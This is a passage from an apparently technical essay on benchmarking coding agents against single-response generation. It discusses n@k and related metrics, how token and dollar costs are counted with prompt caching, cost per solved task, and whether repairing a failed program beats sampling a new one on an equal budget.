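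Suppose the pool holds ten programs, of which four pass the visible tests, and two of those four are correct. A random group of three has a one-in-six chance of containing no program that passes the visible tests. Otherwise the system submits a program that passes, which is correct half the time, so 1@3 is 5/6 × 1/2, or 41.7%. For the same pool, pass@1 is 20% and pass@3 is 53.3%. When n equals k, n@k is the same as pass@k.

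For a system that revises its work, Gehring and colleagues count each turn as a sample. A 1@3 score can then describe one conversation in which the model writes up to three programs, with test results in between, or three independent programs from which the visible tests select one. (The conversation ends as soon as a program passes the visible tests, so it may use less than its allowance.)

Conclusions from Zheng and colleagues' results for GPT-4o on CodeContests, a set of contest problems, depend on how attempts are counted. A single response solved 17.0% of the problems, up to three turns with feedback solved 23.1%, and three independent responses, with the visible tests used to choose one, solved 27.6%. Feedback appears to add six points when the first two results are compared as pass@1 scores, but it was 4.5 points behind when the numbers of samples and submissions were equal. GPT-4o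 dates from 2024, and a newer model might well give a different order, but the comparison would still need a score for independent responses. In the same study, the pass@10 of Llama 3.1 70B kept rising with more turns, while its 10@100 was best at three turns or fewer.

The scheme also covers hybrid systems that combine sampling several candidates with feedback over several turns. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) describes a system that generates several candidates at each turn, uses a trained model to pick one, runs it on the visible tests and uses the result in the next turn. Three turns of five candidates would use up to 15 samples for one submission.

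| Procedure | Programs written | Submitted | n@k | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 1 | 1 | 1@1 | Pass@1 |
| Ten responses, hidden tests find the winner | 10 | 10 | 10@10 | Pass@10 |
| Ten responses, visible tests choose one | 10 | 1 | 1@10 | Best-of-10 |
| Agent that writes ten versions and submits the last | 10 | 1 | 1@10 | Pass@1 |
| Three such agent runs, hidden tests find the winner | 30 | 3 | 3@30 | Pass@3 |
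| Three such agent runs, a reviewing model chooses one | 30 | 1 | 1@30 | Pass@1 |

The last column has the same label for procedures that wrote 1, 10 and 30 programs. This also happens on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, which, according to SWE-bench, covers everything from simple agent loops to "multi-rollout and review type systems". Their resolution rates can be compared as results of one submission each, but not as results of equal effort.

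The n@k rate works less well for repositories than for contest problems. On a contest problem, every turn produces a complete program, so samples are easy to count. An agent in a repository may make twenty calls to read files and then change two lines, and it is unclear how many samples that is. The count is rough even for contest problems. Zheng and colleagues leave out the extra call in which the model reasons before coding, and they acknowledge that the fairest comparison would use total tokens and model size. For agents in repositories, it makes more sense to report the computation used instead of the number of samples, along with the number of submissions.

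### Should agents be judged on single runs?

In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that repeated sampling is the wrong model for agents. Generating fifty completions of a short function is easy, but an agent run may take dozens of tool calls and leave changes in its environment that someone has to reset. An engineer therefore runs the agent once "and need[s] it to work", so a benchmark should estimate the chance that a single attempt succeeds, using a modest number of reruns.

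The metric they propose, reliability@k, is Chen and colleagues' formula with n as the number of independent runs and c as the number that pass every test. For any k above 1, it still counts a set of k runs as a success if at least one of them passes. System A would have a reliability@3 of 87.5% despite failing half of its runs. Only reliability@1 matches the argument, and it is the same as ordinary pass@1 averaged over reruns. Measuring whether an agent works every time requires pass^k.

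Jiang, Zheng and colleagues also warn against the mistake of putting the number of unit tests into the formula in place of the number of runs. An agent that passes four of ten tests in one run then gets a "pass@5" of 97.6%, and one that passes two of five gets 100%. In their simulated data, the mistake raised scores that were between 0 and 0.12 to about 0.96 or more. They claim that it is current practice but demonstrate it only in their own benchmark software, CodeBench, which is weak evidence.

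Another variant counts a run as successful only if the code also passes a scan for seven insecure patterns. In a trial with 240 generated programs, this requirement changed none of the three agents' scores. However, a program with one flagged pattern could still pass, so the trial provides little evidence about whether such a metric would be useful.

*Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (Brooker, 2026) supports the underlying argument, calling pass@k "exponentially forgiving". A 20-sided die lands on a chosen number only 5% of the time, but its pass@100, the chance of landing on that number at least once in 100 rolls, is 99.4%. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, makes an exception for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no human in the loop. Rabanser and colleagues consider unreliability more tolerable in coding assistants, where a person reviews the output before it takes effect. The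 two positions are compatible, because a reviewer can limit the damage from one bad patch but would still need time to read ten patches in search of a good one. Several attempts are worth having when a program can check them instead.

Such cases are common in software. If a bug comes with a test that reproduces it, or a task asks for faster code and the old version can supply the expected outputs, a developer can easily run ten candidates and discard the failures. Judging an agent on one run would then understate what the developer can get from it. But pass@10 would also be the wrong score, because the system can be given the same check and apply it before submitting. The fair measure is the success rate of the whole procedure, ten runs and check included, with one submission. It equals pass@10 only if the check is as good as the hidden tests. I think Jiang, Zheng and colleagues are right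 about single submissions, but their argument does not require the submission to come from a single run.

### Partial credit

SWE-bench gives no credit for a patch that passes most of the tests but not all of them. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code once on each of five SWE-bench Verified tasks, all from the astronomy library Astropy, without letting it execute anything. It resolved one task, for a score of 20%, but its patches passed an average of 80% of the hidden tests, which would have been its score with partial credit.

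The 80% figure is even less meaningful than it looks. One patch passed 644 of 646 tests but fixed nothing, because those 644 tests already passed before the agent started and the two it failed were the ones that checked the repair. By the published test counts, an empty patch for every task would have passed 93% of the tests on average, more than the agent's patches did, since they broke twelve working tests. Counting only the fail-to-pass tests would remove this distortion, and here it also gives 20%.

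Chen and colleagues also rejected the share of tests passed as a metric when they evaluated on APPS. The benchmark's creators had reported it only to reduce noise in results where models solved almost no problems. Anthropic, however, recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. In its example, a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. All-or-nothing scoring suits bug fixes, since half a fix is usually useless. But three of four requested features may be quite useful, and for tasks like that a benchmark can score each part and still report the share of tasks completed in full.

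### Runs that end without a submission

An agent may run out of steps, time or money before it submits anything, and a single response may reach its token limit halfway through a function. If a system finishes 80 of 100 tasks and solves 60, leaving out the unfinished runs raises its score from 60% to 75%. Every run therefore belongs in the denominator, unless the evaluation setup was at fault, in which case the experimenter should repeat the run.

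Researchers have handled unfinished work in several ways. Gehring and colleagues submit the latest program when a conversation reaches its turn limit. Under Zheng and colleagues' formula, a system submits nothing if no candidate has passed the visible tests. The two rules give the same score on contest problems, because a correct program must pass both the visible and the hidden tests. The scores can differ in a repository, because an unfinished patch may be correct but fail a faulty test that the agent wrote. Hassid and colleagues discard responses that hit the token limit, then rank the rest. Anyone can see that a response was cut off, so this selection rule is fair as long as the discarded responses still count toward the budget.

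When comparing agents with single-pass generation, it seems best to grade whatever exists when the limit is reached. For an agent, this is the state of the repository, and for a single response, it is any code that can be extracted from it. The number of runs that reached the limit should appear next to the score, since a large number may mean that the limit was too tight for one of the systems. Chen and colleagues did something similar for slow programs. On the hardest APPS problems, they reported a pass@1000 of 3.23%, along with a figure of 5.85% that also counts programs that failed no test but exceeded the three-second limit on some.

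## What an attempt costs

To compare the effort behind two submissions, an experimenter has to choose a unit of measurement, and that choice can determine which system appears to take less effort. Most of the difficulty arises because an agent rereads nearly all of its input at every step.

### Why input grows faster than the number of steps

A language model keeps no memory between calls. The harness therefore sends the whole conversation again each time, including the original prompt, the model's earlier actions and the output of every tool. Suppose the fixed prompt has P tokens and each step adds a tokens to the history. The first call reads P tokens, the second P + a, the third P + 2a, and the last of T calls reads P + (T − 1)a. The sum is

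total input = TP + aT(T − 1)/2.

The first term is for the prompt, which the model reads T times. The second is for the history, and it grows with the square of the number of steps because the model rereads each tool output at every later step.

An agent that starts with a 10,000-token prompt and adds 2,000 tokens per step reads a total of 2.95 million tokens over 50 steps, 295 times the length of the prompt. Over 100 steps, it would read 10.9 million. Halving the tokens added per step would reduce the 50-step total to 1.73 million, while halving the number of steps would reduce it to 850,000. Generating 50 independent single-pass answers to the same prompt also takes 50 calls, but the model reads only 500,000 tokens in total.

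The formula assumes that the harness keeps the full history. Some harnesses cut or summarize old tool outputs, which slows the growth.

### Prompt caching

Prompt caching lowers the price of this repeated text. When a request begins with the same tokens as a recent one, the server can reuse stored results for that part, and the provider bills those tokens at a reduced rate. In the example, only 108,000 of the 2.95 million tokens are new (the prompt plus 2,000 tokens for each of the 49 later calls). If a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one, the other 2,842,000 count as 284,200. Together, they cost as much as about 392,000 new tokens, or 39 times one reading of the prompt.

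This calculation leaves out the model's output and any charge for writing to the cache. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes, and twice the normal price for an hour. The five-minute charge would raise the total in the example to about 419,000 tokens. The price of reading from the cache is a tenth of the input price on most of Anthropic's models, but a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.1. At a fortieth, the same 50 steps would cost as much as 18 readings of the prompt instead of 39, again leaving out the charge for writing.

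Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, write the cost of a run as

cost = Σₜ [p_cache × hₜ + p_in × (Cₜ − hₜ) + p_out × oₜ].

Here Cₜ is the input at step t, hₜ is the cached part of that input, oₜ is the output, and each p is a price per token. They applied this to 600 published runs by two harnesses, OpenHands and SWE-agent, each with two open-weight models. The published files held the conversations but no token counts, so they rebuilt every request from the messages and simulated the cache. On average 98.6% of the input came from the cache, and charging the full price for all of it overstated the cost by a factor of 7.1.

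That figure assumes nearly perfect caching. It falls to 4.0 when the cache works at 90% efficiency and to 1.45 at 50%. The overstatement also grows with run length, from 5.3 times for runs of under 40 turns to 8.0 times for runs of over 130. A study that ignores caching therefore overstates the cost of agents, especially long-running ones.

The same data support the point about steps. The number of turns explained 84% of the variation in cost between runs (on a logarithmic scale), against 4% for the average size of a tool output. Kumar and Pandey acknowledge that this is partly true by construction, because cost is a sum over turns. But cost also rose faster than the number of turns, roughly as its 1.23rd power, which is consistent with the model rereading its history at each turn. The median tool output was only 118 to 286 tokens, depending on the harness and model, and the median run took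 60 to 134 turns. Real runs thus tend to have more and smaller steps than the example above but a similar total, since 100 steps of 650 tokens each come to 4.2 million. The dataset excludes runs that reached the turn limit, so the longest and most expensive are missing.

The cache sometimes fails. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, review a study by Lawrence that sent twelve harness configurations through one gateway, a service that passes requests on to model providers. Several of Lawrence's cost rankings reversed once the accounting included caching. Claude Code read almost nothing from the cache, while the other harnesses read 56% to 85% of their input from it, and Lawrence traced the failure to the way the gateway translated Claude Code's requests. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found a similar failure on another gateway, where the same job cost $0.08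 through one harness and $1.86 through Claude Code. They calculated that Claude Code would have cost $0.20 with the other harness's share of cached input. Claude Code's cache worked normally with two other models on the same gateway.

Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* reports the same problem for open models run through Claude Code. A high bill can therefore reflect a fault in the connection between a harness and a provider. A buyer who uses that connection still pays the bill, but it is poor evidence of what agents cost in general.

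### Token use on SWE-bench Verified

To measure token use directly, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran the OpenHands agent with eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2, four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On average, a task used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a typical single-turn reasoning problem and 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code. (The abstract gives 1,000 times for both.) Input accounted for most of the cost even with caching. When they analyzed Claude Sonnet 4.5 more closely, cache reads cost the most in every phase of the work, despite their low price. Because the harness carried the history forward unchanged, the formula above applies, and the input's growth is closer to quadratic than to exponential, the term Bai and colleagues use.

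The ratio of 3,500 combines the effect of the agent's loop with the effect of a much larger task, so it doesn't isolate the difference between using an agent and using a single response. The single-turn problems came from a benchmark of reasoning about code and the conversations from a public collection of chats, and neither involved repairing a repository.

Two other studies allow a rough estimate on SWE-bench Verified. Sam-Bodden's single-pass prompts for multi-file bugs contained an average of between 6,900 and 25,400 tokens of code. In *FlowPlan*, Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on 218 tasks from the benchmark, and it used an average of 803,000 tokens per task with Claude Sonnet 5 and 3.4 million with Claude Haiku 4.5. By these figures, the agent used about 30 to 500 times as many tokens. The estimate is crude because the models and the selection of tasks differ,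 and because Sam-Bodden's prompts already showed the model which files to edit. But it is well below 3,500 times, and caching would reduce the difference in cost further.

Costs also varied between runs of the same model on the same task. In Bai and colleagues' data, the most expensive of four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and at the extreme one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. When they ranked the four runs on each task by cost, success rose modestly from the cheapest to the second cheapest and then leveled off. The expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file.

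The models also generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all eight failed than on the 230 that all eight solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Experimenters cannot set a budget by asking an agent to predict its token use, because the models underestimated how much they would use, and their predictions had a correlation of at most 0.39 with the actual figures.

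### What each measure leaves out

| Measure | What it leaves out | What it tends to flatter |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | The length of each call | Long reasoning in one response; agents, when both sides make the same number of calls |
| Output tokens | Everything the model reads | Agents |
| All tokens | The difference between a cached token and a written one | Single-pass generation |
| Tokens by type | The size of the model | Large models |
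| Dollars | The reasons behind the price | Whoever has the cheaper provider or the better-working cache |
| Arithmetic operations | Data movement, and the slowness of writing one token at a time | Systems that write a lot |
| Elapsed time | The number of machines at work | Many samples drawn in parallel |
| Machine time for tests | The model's own work | Single-pass generation that runs nothing |
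| Human review time | All machine costs | Systems whose one answer is usually right |

**Model calls** are easy to count, but they vary widely in size. In one call, the reasoning model that Huang and colleagues studied wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning before a 12-line function. An agent's call to list a directory might produce fifty tokens. Allowing an agent and independent sampling the same number of calls doesn't equalize their token use, because the input to the agent's fiftieth call includes its whole history, while the input for a fiftieth independent sample is only the prompt.

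**Output tokens** include hidden reasoning, which a harness may report separately or not at all. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main experiment, reasoning made up about a third of the models' output. The larger problem with counting only output is that agents read far more than they write. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of harder repository tasks, Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 wrote an average of 16,800 tokens per issue and read 3.7 million. If only output counted, an agent would seem to use little more than twice as many tokens on a repository issue as Huang and colleagues' model used on that one short function.

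The total of **all tokens** has the opposite fault. Sepidband and colleagues use it as their main measure, but 96% to 98% of the unmodified agent's total was cache reads, the cheapest kind of token. They argue that caching reduces the bill without reducing the number of tokens processed. The count does stay the same, but a server does much less work for a cached token than for a new one.

Their own results include a case where a lower token total may not mean a lower cost. AgentDiet, a method that has a second model compress the agent's history, lowered Haiku 4.5's total on SWE-bench Verified from 3.41 to 2.71 million tokens, a saving of 21%. But output rose from 12,000 to 72,300 tokens, cache writes more than doubled, and uncached input rose from almost none to 94,500 tokens. If output costs five times as much as uncached input, a five-minute cache write 1.25 times as much and a cache read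 a tenth as much, the 21% saving in tokens becomes an 87% increase in cost. Using a cheaper model for the compression would reduce this increase, and Kumar and Pandey report that the original AgentDiet study found savings of 21.1% to 35.9% in total cost.

**Tokens by type** counts new input, cache reads, cache writes and output separately, which avoids both errors. However, the four counts don't give a ranking until someone assigns weights to them. Models also split text into tokens differently, so their counts are not quite comparable. Kumar and Pandey used one tokenizer (the program that splits the text) for all their runs, and estimate that their counts could be off by 10% to 20% as a result. Token counts also don't account for model size, although a million tokens take far less computation in a small model than in a large one.

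**Arithmetic operations** do account for model size. A common approximation is two operations per token for each active parameter, an adjustable number in the model that is used to process that token. Researchers can calculate this for open models, but most leading companies do not publish the size of theirs. The approximation also ignores the work of relating each new token to all earlier tokens, which grows during an agent's run. And it treats input and output tokens alike, although a model processes a prompt in parallel and generates its answer one token at a time, which is the main reason output costs more. The operation count therefore understates the cost of serving a long single response.

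**Elapsed time** is how long a developer waits for a result. Ten single-pass answers generated in parallel take only as long as the slowest of them, whereas an agent must finish each step before starting the next. Elapsed time is hard to reproduce because it depends on the provider's load that day, the speed of the test machine and how many machines run at once. However, it measures delays that token counts miss. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* describes turns in which the agent takes no action as adding to the developer's waiting time as well as to token use. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, a guide to one current set of agent rankings, reports both the full time per task and, where available, the part the agent took.

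**Test environments** seldom appear in published costs. An agent may run a project's test suite many times, as may a fixed pipeline that tests its candidate patches, while a lone single-pass answer needs no test runs before grading. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured and capped this machine time. Each of their runs, in which an agent improved a machine-learning program, had 18,000 CPU seconds for Python, or five hours on one processor core. They counted every Python process that the agent started but none of the model's own computation. Somebody also has to build a working container once for each task. Single-pass generation can avoid this work unless it uses tests to choose an answer.

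**Human review** can cost more than everything else, especially if the system returns several patches to choose from. Giving feedback during a run also takes time. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success on hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%, and argues that benchmarks without people in the loop may underestimate how useful agents are. A benchmark that allowed such feedback would have to count the time people spent giving it, since they might have fixed the bug themselves in that time.

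### Dollars for buyers, steadier units for research

Kapoor and colleagues found that simple retries could match elaborate agents on HumanEval at far lower cost. They distinguish two reasons for measuring cost. A company choosing a product needs the current price in dollars, so the comparison should change when prices do. A researcher asking whether one method is better than another needs a result that stays the same over time and does not depend on which company can afford to sell cheaply. They consider it reasonable for such a researcher to control for computation instead of dollars.

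They warn buyers against such substitutes for cost. Mistral promoted one of its models with a chart that used active parameters to represent cost. By that measure, its Mixtral 8x7B cost about the same as Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 the hosting company Anyscale charged twice as much for Mixtral.

The dollar cost of a run can change even if the system doesn't. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. It planned to raise these prices to $3 and $15 on September 1, 2026, but cancelled the increase. In Sepidband and colleagues' data, the average Claude Code run with Sonnet 5 on SWE-bench Pro would cost about $0.36 at the lower prices and $0.54 at the higher ones, assuming five-minute cache writes. Shares of tokens and shares of cost also differed widely in these runs. Output was about 0.6% of the tokens but 18% of the cost, while cache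 reads were 97% of the tokens and 62% of the cost.

A published dollar figure may also contain an error that nobody can correct without the token counts. Bai and colleagues list GPT-5's price for cached input as $0.125 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal rate, but their cost formula uses a fifth. If they calculated with that formula, they counted cached input, the largest category of tokens, at twice its listed price.

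Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing input and output token counts alongside dollar costs so that readers can apply current prices. This was good advice in 2024, but it is no longer enough for agents, because two runs with the same counts can differ severalfold in price if caching worked in only one of them.

Artificial Analysis estimates the cost of each run from its token counts and the model's typical cache hit rate, which it measures continuously, and adds cache-writing charges where the provider has them. This makes results more comparable because they don't depend on how well caching worked on a particular day. It may also hide a real cost, because a harness that regularly breaks the cache is still priced at the model's typical hit rate. For a buyer, the hit rate on the connection they intend to use is more useful.

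Kapoor and colleagues also separate variable costs, which recur with every task, from the fixed cost of developing a system. In a question-answering experiment, they paid to search for shorter prompts that worked equally well, and the savings covered the cost of the search after about 1,350 tasks. A benchmark that reports only the cost per run leaves out the cost of such tuning. This favors the system that was tuned more, which in published comparisons is usually the researchers' own.

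### Cost per solved task

A system that is cheap per attempt may still be expensive if it usually fails. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine the two by dividing the expected cost C of one attempt at a problem by the probability R that the attempt succeeds:

cost-of-pass = C / R.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability R, the first success takes 1/R attempts on average. The cost-of-pass, which is the cost per attempt divided by R, is therefore the expected cost of one correct answer. A system that costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time has a cost-of-pass of $2. If a system never succeeds, its cost-of-pass is infinite.

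There are two ways to extend cost-of-pass to a whole benchmark, and they give different answers. One divides total spending on all runs, including failures, by the number of tasks solved. The other averages the cost-of-pass of the individual tasks. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, each attempt costs $1, and the system solves the first task 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. One attempt at each costs $2 and solves one task on average, so the first method gives $2 per solved task. The tasks have a cost-of-pass of $1.11 and $10, so the second method gives $5.56. The first method suits someone who tries everything once and accepts some failures, and it is usually more practical for coding comparisons. The second suits someone who needs every task solved, but a single impossible task makes the average infinite. Erol and colleagues avoid this by including a human expert among the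 available options, so a task no model can solve costs whatever the expert would charge.

Cost per solved task doesn't account for task difficulty. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the retrieval baseline with GPT-4 Turbo spent $0.13 per task and resolved 1.31% of them, or about $10 per solved task. SWE-agent resolved 12.47%. Its published average cost of $1.59 covers only successful runs, but if each failed run cost between $1.59 and the $4 limit, SWE-agent spent about $13 to $30 per solved task. The baseline was cheaper by this measure, even though it failed on almost 99% of tasks. It solved mostly tasks that were easy for it, and spending more on it would probably not have solved many of the rest.

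In an invented example, system X costs $0.10 per attempt and solves 60 of 100 tasks, or $0.17 per solved task. System Y costs $1 per attempt and solves the same 60 tasks plus another 20, or $1.25 per solved task. Y costs about seven times as much per solved task, but X cannot solve the additional 20 at any price. Replacing X with Y costs an extra $90, or $4.50 for each additional task solved, which may be a bargain for a bug that would take a developer an hour. If a reliable check can identify X's failures, running X first and giving Y only those 40 tasks solves the same 80 for $50, or about $0.63 each. These comparisons require both the success rate and the results for individual tasks.

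The formula also assumes that checking whether an answer is correct costs nothing. When a person has to check, the cost of review belongs in the numerator, and it can reverse the ranking. Suppose reviewing each patch takes $10 of a developer's time. A system that costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 30% of the time costs about $34 per accepted patch, while one that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time costs $20. Leaving out the cost of review would make the first system look ten times cheaper, at $0.33 against $3.33. Expensive agents are therefore easiest to justify when people check the results.

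### What to record

No single measure suits every purpose, so an experimenter should keep the quantities from which others can calculate the measure they need.

| Record for | Quantities |
|---|---|
| Each model call | Model version, provider, start and end time; new input, cache reads, cache writes and their storage period, output and reasoning tokens |
| Each tool or test | Start and end time, processor time, type of machine |
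| Each run | Task, result, number of submissions, human minutes, and the limit that ended the run, if any |
| The whole experiment | Prices and their date, any flat-rate plan, cost of building environments and tuning prompts |

The records should include failed and abandoned runs. Missing values should stay marked as missing, because recording them as zero would make a system look cheaper than it was. Artificial Analysis excludes missing values from its averages for this reason, but this can also distort a result if they come mostly from long runs.

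Token counts in harness logs need checking before anyone adds them up. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that one of Claude Code's logs repeated messages each time the program saved the conversation, so a simple sum would have counted the same tokens more than once. That log's cache-write field was also zero on every request. Where the counts are unreliable, the saved conversation is a useful backup, since Kumar and Pandey could rebuild their counts from the messages alone.

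Readers can use such records to recalculate the price of the work done, but not to learn what another model would have done. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka applied other models' prices to the tokens from 312 of their runs. The total rose from $244 to $9,939 at Claude Opus 5's prices, or to $2,397 if 90% of the input came from the cache. They present this only as a test of sensitivity to prices, because Opus 5 might have taken far fewer steps or many more.

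Recalculating costs cannot undo the effect of a spending limit either. Sepidband and colleagues stopped each run on the SWE-bench tasks at 80 turns, $2 or 25 minutes, whichever came first. If prices halved, $2 would pay for about twice as much work, and some runs that the dollar limit had stopped might succeed. A dollar limit suits a buyer's test, but an experiment that others will repeat later needs a limit in tokens or steps.

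## Repairing a failed program or sampling a new one on the same budget

An agent nearly always uses more computation than a single response, so a higher score may show only that more computation solves more tasks. *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation* (Tian and Chen, 2026) compares ten existing techniques with its own, Specine. These are some of its results for DeepSeek-Coder, an open seven-billion-parameter model, on 300 APPS problems.

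| Technique | APPS: solved | Tokens (millions) | Tokens relative to one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 18.00% | 0.64 | 1 |
| Self-repair | 20.67% | 2.06 | 3 |
| MetaGPT | 24.33% | 25.16 | 39 |
| Specine | 35.33% | 15.16 | 24 |

MetaGPT, in which copies of the model play roles such as architect and engineer, solved 73 APPS problems, compared with 54 for a single response, but used about 39 times as many tokens. The token totals appear to cover all five of the study's benchmarks, so the ratio on APPS alone may differ. The table omits the obvious comparison, which is to sample 39 single responses and use visible tests to choose which one to submit. Tian and Chen gave several of the techniques three executable tests per APPS problem, and could have used the same tests to choose among samples. Without that comparison, the 19 extra problems could be due to the division into roles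 or simply to the extra tokens.

A fair comparison therefore runs the single-pass generator repeatedly until it has used the same budget as the iterative system. Both systems then get many attempts, but only the iterative one uses feedback from its failed attempts. For short programs, the choice after each failed test is whether to repair the program or discard it and sample a new one.

### When repair is the better next step

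Suppose a fresh sample costs c₁ tokens and succeeds with probability p, while a repair costs c₂ and succeeds with probability q. One plan is to draw fresh samples until one succeeds, which costs c₁/p on average. Another is to try one repair first and go back to fresh samples if it fails, which costs c₂ + (1 − q) × c₁/p. The second plan is cheaper when c₂ is less than q × c₁/p, or

q/c₂ > p/c₁.

On a fixed token budget, the better choice between repairing a failed program and sampling a new one is the one with the higher chance of success per token. A repair usually uses more tokens than a fresh sample because its prompt also contains the failed program and the error message, and the model may explain the bug before fixing it. If a repair uses 2.5 times as many tokens, it has to be 2.5 times as likely to work to match a fresh sample.

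The value of p that matters is the one for the task at hand, and each failure is evidence that this task is hard for the model. Suppose success rates vary between tasks according to a Beta(0.3, 0.7) distribution. Its mean is 0.3, but the rates lie mostly toward the extremes, with about a third of tasks below 5%. After k failed samples, the expected value of p is

0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 + k) = 0.3/(1 + k).

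Let a fresh sample cost 2,000 tokens and a repair 5,000, and let q stay at 0.2.

| Failed samples so far | Expected p | Fresh sample: chance per 1,000 tokens | Repair: chance per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.0375 | 0.040 |

Sampling a new program is better after the first and second failures, and repair is better after the third. If every task had the same 30% success rate, a failure would not change the chance that the next sample succeeds, and repair would never become the better choice. Whether repair is worthwhile therefore depends on how unevenly the model's failures are spread across tasks, as well as on how well it debugs.

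The assumption that q stays constant favors repair, since a failed repair also suggests that the bug is hard to fix. If the repair rate on a task is instead uncertain, with a Beta(0.2, 0.8) distribution, the first repair still has a 20% chance of success, but if it fails, the next has only a 10% chance, or 0.02 per 1,000 tokens. Fresh samples are then the better choice again for the next four attempts, and a second repair is worthwhile only after those fail. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to draw many fresh samples and make occasional repairs, without spending long on any one program.

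### Equal numbers of samples

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson et al., 2023) compared repairing failed programs with sampling new ones, using GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a Code Llama model on HumanEval and 300 APPS problems. The model first wrote several programs. For each one that failed, it received the error or a failing test case, explained what was wrong and wrote a repaired version. The researchers counted each program, original or repaired, as one sample and compared the pass rate with repair to pass@k for the same number of independent samples. To keep the experiment affordable, they generated one large pool of programs and repairs per task and drew 1,000 random subsets from it for each setting.

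Whether repair beat independent sampling depended on how the budget was divided. With GPT-4 on APPS, ten initial programs with one repair each gave 1.05 times the pass rate of 20 independent samples, while two initial programs with ten repairs each gave 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 independent samples. GPT-4's best setting improved the pass rate by 8% relative to the baseline. GPT-3.5 gained only marginally on APPS, and only when it began with many programs. At small budgets, repair improved the pass rate little or not at all for any model.

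Olausson and colleagues suggest that starting with more programs makes it likelier that one of them is close to correct. Their data also contain a reason why repeated repairs add so little. In a side experiment, they took 40 failed GPT-4 programs and had GPT-4 attempt 25 repairs from each of several explanations of the bug. With the first of GPT-4's own explanations, 21 of the 40 programs were never repaired and 13 were repaired at least 23 times out of 25. Repairs based on the same explanation mostly succeed or fail together. (In the main experiment every repair came with a new explanation, so the attempts were probably less alike.)

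The design favors repair in two ways. First, counting samples ignores the tokens the model spends on explanations, as the researchers acknowledge. When they counted generated tokens instead, the main trends held, but repair looked somewhat less useful when the system worked on one program at a time. Even that count leaves out the longer prompts that repair requires. Second, the same tests produced the feedback and graded the result, so the repairing model could see an input and expected output from the grader. Independent sampling used these tests only to check whether a program had passed.

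### Simple retries against elaborate agents

Kapoor and colleagues compared published agents for HumanEval with cheap baselines. All of the systems could run the example tests that come with each problem, and a separate set of tests graded the final answer. The "retry" baseline called GPT-4 up to five times at temperature zero, where answers can still vary, and stopped when a program passed the example tests. "Warming" did the same but raised the temperature in steps to 0.5. "Escalation" began with a small Llama model and moved to a more expensive model each time a program failed the example tests, up to GPT-4.

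| System | Solved | Cost for all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one response | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| Reflexion, which writes reflections on its failures | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB, which debugs by tracing execution | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS, which searches a tree of alternatives | 88.0% | $134.50 |

These figures are averages over five runs. Warming matched LDB for less than 40% of the cost, and LATS cost 55 times as much as warming while solving fewer problems. Kapoor and colleagues also tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 versions from June 2023, in case the newer models' training data included more of the benchmark, and found a similar ordering.

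The experiment does not equalize budgets, but that does not matter where the cheaper system scores as well or better. The benchmark is a limitation, because GPT-4 left only about 17 problems unsolved after one response, so debugging had little room to improve the score. The researchers say debugging may still help on harder tasks such as SWE-bench. The results do show that an agent's high HumanEval score was not evidence that its debugging, reflection or search worked.

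### Does repair save tokens?

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, reports a more favorable result with newer models. Seven models released in 2024 and 2025 each had up to four repairs after a failed first answer. All improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. These gains are relative to a single attempt, while repair allowed up to five. For four of the models, Arimbur also drew five independent samples per HumanEval problem and concluded that repair always uses fewer tokens.

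The conclusion depends on when each procedure stops. Repair ended as soon as a program passed, but the resampling totals appear to include all five samples even when the first was correct. For Qwen3, 223,000 tokens over 820 samples is 272 tokens each, which is reasonable for a short prompt and function. If sampling had stopped early, the same total would imply over 900 tokens per sample, about twice the average attempt in the repair run. The last column below estimates how many tokens resampling would have used if it had also stopped at the first correct program. The estimate assumes that a first sample succeeds as often as the first answer in the repair run, and that every task whose first sample fails uses all five.

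| Model | Repair: solved | Repair: tokens | Five samples: solved | Five samples: tokens | Estimated tokens with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 195,000 | 79.9% | 219,000 | 101,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 112,000 | 90.9% | 231,000 | 78,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 155,000 | 86.0% | 255,000 | 101,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 102,000 | 92.7% | 223,000 | 66,000 |

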